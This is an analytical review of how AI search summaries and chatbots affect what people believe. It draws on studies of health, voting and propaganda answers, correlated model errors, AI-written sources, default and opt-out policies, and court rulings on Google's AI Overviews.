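The summaries' sources were slightly less credible than the first few links but clearly more credible than the first page as a whole, where half of the links led to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. Clicks on the first link fall the most when Google shows a summary, so the top row is closest to what people would otherwise have read. The index covered only 60% of the summaries' sources and 49% of the ordinary links, so these comparisons cover the better-known sites.

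Other studies mostly found better sources in ordinary search results. Agnoli and colleagues found that the sources of health summaries scored a little lower than the top five links on four of six quality measures. Grossman and colleagues found that ordinary Google results were more likely to include government and educational sites. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that AI search links to fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones.

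The quality of the sources is a poor guide to the quality of the answer, however. In the audit, how credible a summary's sources were had little to do with whether they supported its claims. When Agnoli and colleagues graded summaries using doctors' criteria, those without sources did about as well as the rest. Researchers therefore have to compare the answers, rather than their sources, to find out which kind of search misinforms people more.

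### Propaganda and conspiracy theories

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, compared chatbots, search summaries and ordinary links on the same questions. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, to choose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them, and write two questions about each. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

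Six chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results. The summaries built into Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo failed more often than the ordinary results, but the companies differed widely. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of those they covered. Overall, the built-in answers did worse than chatbots that people mostly have to open themselves.

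NPR judged links and AI answers by different standards. A page of links passed if at least one relevant link did not repeat the false story uncritically, while a summary passed only if it challenged the story. The standard for links is a fair test of whether the truth was available on the page, but a searcher might click one of the bad links. The comparison therefore probably makes ordinary search look better than it is in practice, which strengthens the result for chatbots and weakens the one for summaries.

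The test also had only 30 questions, which Google called rare and unrepresentative of normal use. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of them. Without a summary, the searcher gets only the links, so a tool with poor summaries that rarely appear can do less damage than one with better summaries that appear almost every time.

*Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) reports a study of Google searches about two conspiracy theories over a week in January 2026. One holds that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to change the weather. The other treats "15-minute cities", an idea for putting shops and services within a short walk, as a plot to control residents.

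The summaries generally debunked both theories, though often by calling them misinformation without explaining why. They did worse on 15-minute cities, the newer subject, where 12.5% of summaries presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Queries that used the conspiracy theory's language, such as "15 minute city segregation", produced noticeably different summaries from neutral queries.

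Someone who avoided the summaries wouldn't necessarily have been better informed, because the ordinary results for these queries included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories. The researchers don't give a comparable percentage for those results, so the 12.5% can't be read as an increase.

People can also use AI Overviews to deceive others. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports on an FBI case against an Oregon man and an accomplice who allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. According to the FBI, false AI Overviews helped convince the women that the man was a professional American football player. False web pages could have fooled some of them without AI, but a link to an obscure website at least shows where the claim comes from, while a summary repeats it on Google's own page.

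### What people learn from AI and from ordinary search

Researchers have to assign people at random to AI or ordinary search and then test what they know, because comparing answers doesn't show what people end up believing.

In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared chatbots with search engines in a study of 2,858 people. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of these topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. This remained true when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

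*The Rise of AI Search* summarises two other randomised experiments, in which AI search tools halved the time people needed for a task. People using these tools were about as accurate as people using ordinary search, but only when the AI was correct. People did worse with AI answers than without them in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and much worse in those by Marcoccia and colleagues, where the AI was nearly always wrong.

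These results could be explained by people following AI answers fairly closely, whether or not the answers are right. If so, people using an accurate AI do about as well as they would with ordinary search and take less time, while people using an inaccurate one do worse. How well they do on a given kind of question depends mainly on how often the AI answers that kind correctly, so an average over all searches could hide serious problems in some subjects.

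The British experiment is the strongest evidence that AI leaves people no less informed, but it tested chatbots in short sessions, in one country, with models that are now out of date. Participants also had a research task, whereas someone who sees an AI Overview while looking for something else makes less effort, and could learn less from the summary or be less careful with it. Without the summary, though, they might have learned nothing from the links. None of these experiments randomly hid Google's summaries and then tested what people believed.

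### Health answers

A wrong answer about health can do far more damage than one about a museum. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health questions that OpenAI built to test AI, into Google. Doctors had listed what each answer should include and avoid, and an AI model graded Google's summaries against those lists. In an earlier check, the model had agreed with doctors slightly more often than doctors agreed with one another.

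For 2,065 of the summaries, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid. Of these summaries, 22.2% contained at least one such claim. One mistake on the doctors' lists was advising blood level checks every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

The 22.2% covers only questions on which doctors had foreseen a particular mistake, and some of the mistakes were not harmful, so it isn't the share of all health summaries that are dangerous. If the remaining summaries contained no such errors, the rate for the whole test would be about 13%. The questions averaged 44 words, much longer than ordinary searches, but the main results were similar for the shorter ones.

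The summaries did better on the 413 questions that called for urgent care, giving suitable advice 94.9% of the time and failing to do so in about 21 cases. Missing information was a more common problem than false statements. It accounted for 89% of the points the summaries lost for accuracy, and the summaries earned only 21.6% of the points available for completeness.

An incomplete summary does little harm if people read on, but they open fewer websites when Google shows a summary. A person could read a correct paragraph about a child's head injury and never reach the list of warning signs on a hospital's website.

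Agnoli and colleagues compared the summaries' sources with the top five links but didn't grade those links against the doctors' lists. A single web page might also leave out much of what the doctors wanted or address a different patient's problem. The study therefore shows that health summaries contain worrying errors, but not that people would have found better advice elsewhere.

### Voting answers

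Voting rules are easier to check, because each state publishes its deadlines. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a non-profit commissioned a test of seven AI products, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the problem could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

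About a third of Claude's answers to these questions contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Someone who relied on Claude's dates could have lost the chance to vote.

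Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The non-profit says it got comparable results on Claude's website.

The average of 13.9% gives each product's answers about equal weight, but people don't use the products equally. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the four other than Claude, three of them Google's, must have averaged about 7% wrong or outdated answers. Far more Americans read Google's summaries than use Claude, so the typical voter probably faced an error rate closer to 7% than to one in three. But with that larger audience, Google could still have shown wrong voting information to more people than Claude did.

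Other tests found very different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a May test in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. In the October sample, 5.1% of answers to all questions, including those about candidates, contained a clear error. The chatbots may have improved in between, but the tests also used different products, questions and definitions of an error.

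A voter who doesn't ask an AI might check the state's election website, read an old news article or do no research at all. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that leading AI products don't consistently direct voters to the official site, which would correct many of these errors. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters are unlikely to spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. A year earlier, Velez would have said voters were better off with an internet search, but AI tools have become more accurate.

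Voters could also have found an outdated deadline through ordinary search. The October test didn't record what was on the linked pages, so it can't show how many more voters the AI answers misled than search would have.

### Where the net effect is known

The strongest evidence on the net effect concerns people who set out to research a political topic with a chatbot. In the British experiment, they ended up about as well informed as people who used a search engine. NPR's test suggests that chatbots handle foreign propaganda better than ordinary search results do, and that search summaries handle it worse, though the test measured what the tools displayed, not what people believed.

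Errors in AI summaries about health and voting are well documented, but we don't know whether people who read the summaries make more mistakes about medicines or deadlines than they would have made with links alone. We also lack this comparison for the everyday factual searches that make up much of Google's traffic. For those searches, a summary that is right at least nine times in ten could easily inform people better than a hurried look at the first link, or no look at all.

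Summaries can do harm even if they don't change the total number of wrong beliefs. If they corrected 1,000 people about a film's release date and gave 1,000 others the wrong voter registration deadline, the total would stay the same, but some people would lose their vote.

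## What happens when everyone gets the same wrong answer?

Suppose a million people ask the same question and each has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer. On average, 50,000 people will be wrong, whether they all use one source or each use a different one. With separate sources, the number will nearly always be close to 50,000, but if everyone believes one shared answer, it will be either zero or a million.

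How much the number varies depends on the correlation between people's errors. For N people with error rate e, and a correlation of r between any two of them, the variance of the number misled is

variance = N × e × (1 − e) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the number typically falls from the average. For a million people and a 5% error rate, it is:

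| Errors | r | Average number misled | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 50,000 | 218 |
| Weakly correlated | 0.01 | 50,000 | 21,800 |
| Fully shared | 1 | 50,000 | 218,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation 100 times as large, because it applies to every pair among a million people.

Google's users ask many different questions, so its hourly total of wrong answers could be fairly steady even if everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer. In that case, if the million people were split equally among 1,000 unrelated questions, the standard deviation of the total would be about 6,900.

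If every wrong belief does equal harm, the expected harm is the same in all these cases. But some harms depend on how many people make the same mistake. If 5% of voters in each of 20 equal-sized counties miss the registration deadline, few results are likely to change. If the same number of people all live in one of those counties, hardly anyone there can vote. A neighbour who has read the same summary is also less likely to correct the mistake.

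### The same question can get different answers

Two people who type the same query may see different AI Overviews, which makes them less likely to get the same wrong answer. When Grossman and colleagues ran queries twice, the summaries' sources changed more than the ordinary search results did. When they changed the wording slightly, the overlap between the summaries' sources fell to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, 29% lower than for two runs of an identical query. The text of the summaries changed too.

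However, different sources don't always produce different answers. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved different sources, but the answers were worded similarly. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), the links behind AI answers changed over two months, but the topics the answers covered stayed largely the same.

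Errors can be highly correlated even when answers vary. Suppose an assistant is always right on 90% of questions and wrong half the time on the other 10%. Its error rate is still 5%, and people who ask the same hard question often get different answers. But if a million people all ask the same randomly chosen question and believe the answers they get, the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.47 and the standard deviation of the number misled is 150,000, because all the errors fall on the same 10% of questions.

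*Ask Again* (2026), a study of lists in AI answers, found that some prompts produce much steadier lists than others, while topic and country matter far less. Average variation is therefore a poor guide to whether people asking a particular question will all see the same mistake.

### What a second opinion is worth

Shared errors also make it less useful to compare sources. If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time:

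3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If all three make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who consults all three is then no better informed than someone who consults one, but may feel surer because the sources agree.

Most assistants probably fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

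both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

When two models have error rates of p₁ = 10% and p₂ = 5% on false claims, both are wrong on 0.5% of those claims if their errors are independent, and on 5% if their errors overlap as much as possible.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their text answers. At that correlation, the two models in the example would both be wrong 2.1% of the time. When the first accepted a false claim, the second would accept it too about 21% of the time, compared with 5% if their errors were independent. Asking a second assistant would still be worthwhile, because it would catch roughly four out of five of the first one's errors.

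Asking the same assistant repeatedly helps much less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. The variance formula implies that N such agents are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones, so ten agents were worth about 1.4. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent working alone (70.2%).

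People can also catch errors by asking a question the other way round. If a model agrees both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, one of its answers must be wrong, and people can see that without knowing the right one. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their text answers were exposed because both models contradicted themselves in this way. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so it didn't contradict itself.

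### Do rival assistants make the same mistakes?

Someone who distrusts Google's summaries can ask another company's chatbot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how much such chatbots differ, using answers from two public rankings of language models. One ranking covered 71 models and the other 349, and each ranking used more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the smaller ranking and 42% in the larger one. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

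Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. As assistants improve, people may therefore encounter fewer errors, but competing assistants may share more of the errors that remain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user wouldn't know which one to believe.

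Some of this agreement may come from the test rather than from how the models were built. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can fail together just because some questions are hard. A tempting wrong option could also attract both people and models. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got "wrong", and flaws in the test caused some of that agreement.

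Forecasts have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But even good forecasters who work separately will tend to be wrong in the same direction, because when an unlikely event happens, all of them will have put its probability too low. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data.

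Multiple-choice tests could make shared failure look rarer than it is for people who use assistants, since they mostly type open questions. When dozens of models choose from a short list of options, one may pick the right answer by luck. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covered 67 models and found that they almost never all failed on the same multiple-choice question, but sometimes did on open-ended maths and code. For a set of hard science questions, changing only the answer format changed which of these two patterns the results followed.

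Choosing a second assistant from a different company may matter less than choosing an accurate one. Gorbett and colleagues also judged claims by reading the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers read the activity a second way, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

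Assistants that search the web can also share an error because they read the same page. *The AI Slop Loop* (Lily Ray, 2026) reports that Thomas Germain's blog post about his invented hot dog title fooled Google and ChatGPT but not Claude. A Google user would have avoided the error by switching to Claude, but not by switching to ChatGPT.

### When everyone follows the best adviser

Economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry, borrowed from farming, is that one unexpected shock could hit everyone at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can make decisions worse even without a shock.

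In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm hires the candidate the algorithm ranked second, whereas by making its own ranking it might find someone the algorithm underrated. When the algorithm is only somewhat better than the firms' own judgement, each firm can gain by using it whatever the other does, yet the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had ranked the candidates themselves. This problem disappears when the algorithm is good enough, since a perfect ranking would always pick the two best people.

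Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate a larger market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked interviewees at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. But some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, and careful human recruiters would have turned them down too.

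The harm may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there, though it left open whether the same is true of other models.

In most searches, unlike in hiring, one person's correct answer doesn't use up anyone else's. Two people can learn when the same museum opens. The theory fits better when people compete for what an assistant recommends, such as a flat or a restaurant table. Each of them may be right to ask the most accurate assistant, but if they all do, they will go after the same few places.

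### One fix can reach everyone

When many people see the same wrong answer, the mistake is easier to notice, and any of them can report it. The company can then change the answer for everyone, whereas nobody can correct a million people who have each misread a different web page. Microsoft, for example, suppressed Bing's summaries for queries that had failed NPR's test.

A fix may cover only the wording that people complained about. Google once displayed a claim that no African country begins with K, although Kenya does. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, Google had taken the claim from posts written by ChatGPT and shown it as a "featured snippet", a passage copied to the top of the results. In a social media thread, Hilton wrote that Google fixed the query after it went viral, but another user replied that two reworded versions still gave the old answer.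 Ashley MacIsaac had the same problem when the false claim about him came back in searches that included a town.

Variation between answers protects some people from an error, but it also means that a company may not see the error when it tries the query itself. A correction changes only future answers, so people who have already read the old one won't know about the change unless they search again or somebody tells them.

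Central control can also introduce errors. An update that improves most answers could make others worse for everyone who has the assistant by default.

### Do wrong answers end up as sources?

A correction may not last if other websites have already repeated the mistake, since an assistant can find it there again. This happened after AI Overviews suggested mixing glue into pizza sauce in May 2024, one of its first well-known errors. Roytburg (2024) reports in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* that after news sites covered the error, The Verge found Google still recommending glue, now citing a Business Insider article about the mistake. Fortune's reporters later tried several similar searches and got no AI Overview.

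In that case, an AI answer led to a web page that a later AI answer cited. The claim about African countries also passed from a chatbot to a web page to Google, although Google showed a snippet copied from the page.

More often, the evidence shows only that an assistant used an AI-written page, not that the page began as an AI answer:

- Perplexity, an AI search engine, told Ray about a Google update of September 2025 that never happened. It cited two company blogs whose posts Ray identified as AI-written.
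- Google's AI Overviews described a Texas company as having won an award for its rapid expansion, according to ProPublica's *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026). The details came from an apparently fictional website, which reporters traced to a firm that sells an AI website builder. The firm took the site down after they asked about it.
- ChatGPT's GPT-5.2 model cited Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia, in tests by the Guardian that Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes.

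Ray's "working theory" is that there is a wider loop in which one AI-written article invents a detail, automated websites copy it, and assistants treat the repetition as confirmation. Several sites repeated the story of the September update, but Ray didn't establish which had copied which.

AI-written sources are common enough for such a loop to be possible. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the cited pages it could read, a detection program classified about 16% as AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true share may be higher, because the program missed almost a third of the articles in a test set from websites known for AI-written news.

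In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) report a much higher figure for ChatGPT, 42.7% in June 2026. They used a different detection program, and most of their questions asked for the best products, places or people, which attract a lot of marketing. Neither study checked whether the AI-written pages were wrong.

Druck and Smith also simulated the loop. They had a model answer a question using real web pages, turned its answers into articles, and added those to the pages it could use next time. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the answers ended up essentially the same every time. In one analysis, the models cited 38.9% of their own articles, compared with 9.4% of other AI-written pages and 7.4% of human-written ones.

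New human writing would probably slow the process, but the simulations didn't add any. Druck and Smith don't claim to have proved that the process is already happening. The simulations also left out factual questions, so they show that answers can become more alike but not whether they become less true.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured accuracy as they gradually added AI-written articles to the pages available for 1,000 questions. When 67% of the pages were AI-written, about 80% of the top ten search results were too, but the share of correct answers stayed between 68% and 70%. The articles were fairly reliable because a model had written them from the original pages. When Yu and colleagues added deliberately misleading articles instead, accuracy fell by at most about 2.6 percentage points.

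An audit of accuracy alone would have found almost nothing wrong in the first experiment. But most of the evidence now came from a single model, so an error by that model could affect many more answers at once.

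## What happens when people can choose, delay or refuse the assistant?

A company can change how an assistant reaches people without changing the model. It can add an off switch, keep the assistant off until people turn it on, make them choose, put the answer behind a button or move it down the page. Courts can also hold the company liable for false answers. That makes some errors more expensive for the company but doesn't change the placement.

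### Off switches

An off switch is the mildest of these changes. The assistant stays on by default, so people who like it are unaffected, and anyone who dislikes it can turn it off if they find the switch.

Endicott (2026), in *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap*, reports that licensed organisers of meetings in Teams, Microsoft's video-calling software, can now turn off Copilot and two other AI tools more easily. The organiser decides for the whole meeting, so a participant who doesn't want AI to summarise what they say still depends on the organiser to turn the tools off.

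*Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge's AI* (Vivek, 2026) describes a switch in a test version of Microsoft's Edge browser that disables AI running on the user's own computer. It is unclear which features the switch turns off, and someone who uses it might still get AI answers from Microsoft's servers.

Other companies advertise the absence of AI. Singh (2026) notes in *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI* that when a user wanted an AI-free experience, Google Search pointed them to its rival DuckDuckGo, where people can keep the AI features off. The AI features in Mozilla's Firefox browser are opt-in, and the note-taking app Obsidian has AI only if people add a plug-in. When Apple introduced its AI features for the iPhone, people had to turn them on.

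Singh gives no figures for how many people use these switches. In a poll attached to the article, 64% of 104 readers wanted fewer AI features, 26% wanted better controls and 2% wanted more features. People who vote in a poll about unwanted AI are unlikely to be typical, and those who want fewer features don't necessarily turn them off.

### Few opt-outs don't prove satisfaction

Even good figures on opt-outs would be hard to interpret. A person has to want the assistant off, know that a switch exists and get around to using it:

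share who opt out = share who want it off × share of those who know about the switch × share of those who use it

Suppose 30 people in 100 want AI summaries off and half of them know about the switch. If 34% of those 15 never get around to using it, about ten people opt out. The company could report that 90% of its users kept the feature, but 20 of those 90 didn't want it. The 34% is Allcott and colleagues' estimate of the share of people who are persistently inattentive to their choice of search engine, and the share for AI features could be quite different.

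Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser. In their simulations of the US desktop search market, 22.4% of Edge users have switched to Google, but 33.8% would use Google if everyone had to choose. About a third of the people who would choose Google are therefore still using Bing.

Making everyone choose a search engine would benefit Edge users by an average of $41.73 a year. Essentially all of that would go to the 11 in 100 who would switch to Google, who would gain roughly $370 each. The figure is imprecise because the experiment included few Bing users, but it shows that people can keep a default even when they would gain a lot by changing it.

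However, low opt-out rates may reflect indifference rather than hidden dissatisfaction. When Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews for two weeks, hardly anyone noticed. People who don't notice when a summary is missing have little reason to look for a way to remove it.

### Opt-in and active choice

People who overlook an opt-in assistant avoid the errors they would be exposed to if it were on by default, but some of them miss a tool they would like. For example, hardly any free ChatGPT users used a reasoning model when they had to select it themselves.

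An active choice prevents people from getting the assistant, or going without it, through inattention. In the search experiment, hardly anyone switched from Google to Bing when asked to choose, which may make an active choice seem pointless for AI assistants too.

Asking people to choose could have a larger effect for AI summaries than it did for search engines. People rejected Bing partly because they had never tried it, whereas most people who used Google before 2024 know what a results page without an AI summary is like. If a company asked them whether they wanted summaries, they would be choosing between two familiar options. Only about a fifth of Americans told YouGov that AI summaries should be the default, though people may choose differently on a real settings screen than in a survey, particularly if they barely notice the summaries.

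Asking people to make an active choice interrupts them. One question is a minor nuisance, but if every app asks about every AI feature, people may press whichever button makes the question go away. Their answers would then be little better evidence of what they want than an untouched default.

### Simulated choice screens and trial periods

Allcott and colleagues used their model to predict how several policies would affect the US desktop search market. The table shows Google's share of searches and the change in consumer surplus, which is the monetary value people get from their search engine. The researchers inferred that value largely from how much they had to pay people to switch.

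| Simulated policy | Google's share | Gain or loss per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | $0 |
| Choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Active choice in Chrome and Edge | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

A choice screen in Chrome moves Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, much like the active choice in the experiment.

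Making Bing the default everywhere raises its share by 39 percentage points but costs people about $73 each a year. The loss falls on inattentive people who strongly prefer Google and never switch back. This estimate depends on a cap of $25 per two weeks on how much anyone can value one engine over the other. Raising the cap to $50 increases the loss to about $110 a year, so the finding that people lose is more reliable than the exact amount.

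A trial followed by a choice lowers Google's share by 15 points at almost no net cost. People get two weeks to find out whether they like Bing, and then even the inattentive have to decide. The simulation assumes that this happens once every six years, when someone replaces their computer. For a Chrome user, the calculation is approximately:

(2 ÷ 312) × (−$83.75) + (310 ÷ 312) × $0.61 ≈ $0.07 a year

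The first term is the cost of having Bing as the default for two of the 312 weeks in six years, and the second is the benefit of a better-informed choice for the other 310. If people had to repeat the trial every year, the cost would exceed the benefit, but by only a few dollars.

Of the policies on this list, requiring users of both browsers to make an active choice benefits consumers most, but it also slightly increases Google's share. Nearly all of the benefit goes to Edge users who prefer Google. A regulator who looked only at market share would miss that active choice had given more people the product they wanted.

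### Why the simulations don't predict errors

All these figures concern competition between Google and Bing. The model doesn't include false answers, and both companies put AI summaries on their results pages. Whether moving people from one to the other leads to more errors depends on how often each company shows a summary and how often it is wrong:

change in wrong answers per 100 searches = share of searches that move × (b − g)

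Here b and g are the numbers of wrong AI answers per 100 searches on Bing and Google. If Google shows a summary on 42% of searches and 9% of those summaries are wrong, g is about 3.8. The Bing figures that follow are invented. Suppose 18% of Bing's summaries are wrong, twice Google's rate. If Bing shows summaries on 20% of searches, b is 3.6, and moving 15% of searches from Google to Bing hardly changes the number of errors. If Bing shows them on 42% of searches, as Google does, b is about 7.6, and the same move adds about 0.6 wrong answers per 100 searches. The effect of a change in market share therefore depends on how often each search engine shows summaries, as well as how often those summaries are wrong.

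Consumer surplus doesn't measure errors either. Someone who likes getting a quick answer will value the service that provides it, even if the answer is false and they never find out.

A company could copy the trial by switching an assistant on for two weeks and then asking people whether to keep it. People would learn whether the assistant was fast and convenient, but the experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that they would probably not learn how often it was wrong unless somebody told them the right answers. The trial could even make matters worse if people noticed no mistakes in two weeks and concluded that there had been none. To help people judge accuracy, the company would have to know which of the answers they had read were wrong and show them those answers when asking whether to keep the assistant.

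### Answers on request or further down the page

A company could also keep the assistant on but show its answers only when someone presses a button. This mainly reduces exposure. People who don't care enough to press it never see the answer, right or wrong, and people who do press it seem to accept errors almost as readily as they do when advice appears automatically.

Suppose summaries are available on 42 of every 100 searches and people open a quarter of them. They then see summaries on about ten searches instead of 42. The number of wrong answers they see may not fall by the same proportion, because people might open summaries mostly for difficult questions, where AI is more likely to fail. They also miss many correct answers, or spend longer finding them.

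Moving summaries down the page is a smaller change, since people who want them can scroll. In Agarwal and Sen's data, summaries lower on the page were associated with a smaller loss of clicks. In the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, they still changed attitudes, but by less. Lower placement therefore probably reduces the influence of summaries without making them harmless.

### What competition law has changed

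After a US court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search, Judge Amit Mehta issued an opinion on remedies in September 2025. According to Badini (2025), in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, the two sides disagreed about what the opinion meant and proposed competing judgments, so the judge issued a final decision on 5 December. That decision notes that the September opinion included new findings about generative AI (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

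The remedies apply to assistants as well as search. According to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*, Google can't make payments to a partner depend on the partner keeping Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app for more than a year, and it can't stop partners from distributing rival AI products. In a text of the judgment from the Department of Justice, the one-year limit is broader and covers "any Google GenAI Product". The September opinion's list, which Picker (2025) reproduces in *Antitrust*, also bars Google from paying for the placement of one app on condition that the partner installs another.

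Under the judge's search remedies, a phone maker can put a rival assistant next to Gemini and reconsider its deal with Google every year. But Google keeps Chrome and can still pay to be the default. MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* explains that the judge thought banning such payments could harm partners such as Apple. The remedies last six years and, in Badini's account, avoid making Google redesign its products. They give other companies more freedom to choose an assistant for their customers, but don't include a way for searchers to switch off AI Overviews.

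Google must also share some of its search data with qualified rivals. In a more speculative simulation by Allcott and colleagues, giving Bing access to Google's data left Google's share at 88.9%. Most people wouldn't learn that Bing had improved, because they wouldn't be using it.

Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) mentions that Google is introducing an opt-out from AI Overviews, its search summaries, in Britain under a binding order from the competition regulator, the CMA. The opt-out is in Search Console, Google's tool for website owners, so publishers can keep their pages out of the summaries, but readers still get them. If many reliable publishers opted out, the summaries might have to draw on worse sources.

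In Germany, a group of plastic surgeons invoked the EU's Digital Markets Act in a lawsuit over Google's AI Overviews. The act forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services above those of others. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports that a Frankfurt court rejected the argument. The court treated AI Overviews as search results, not as a separate product that Google could favour. If other courts agree, this part of the law will be of little use against AI answers that a company builds into its own search engine.

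### The Munich ruling on false summaries

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a German publishing house and "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Ja" (yes), followed by claims that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions, often changed its name and ignored complaints, and by advice not to pay unjustified bills. Google's AI had confused the publisher with other companies, much as it had confused Ashley MacIsaac with another man. The first source cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

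The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and directed the lawyers to an online form, which they used. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Its later summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

On 28 May a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted most of the interim injunction that the publisher and its subsidiary requested. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the banned claims.

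*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts usually treat a search engine as an indirect source of harm, liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. But a Munich court held Google directly liable because its AI had summarized the results in its own words and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms. It could also have checked the summary against its sources without contacting anyone, but it hadn't, even after the complaint.

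The court also considered whether people need AI Overviews. Earlier rulings had protected search engines because people couldn't make sense of the web without them. The judges reasoned that a list of links already meets that need, so a summary on top of it doesn't deserve the same protection.

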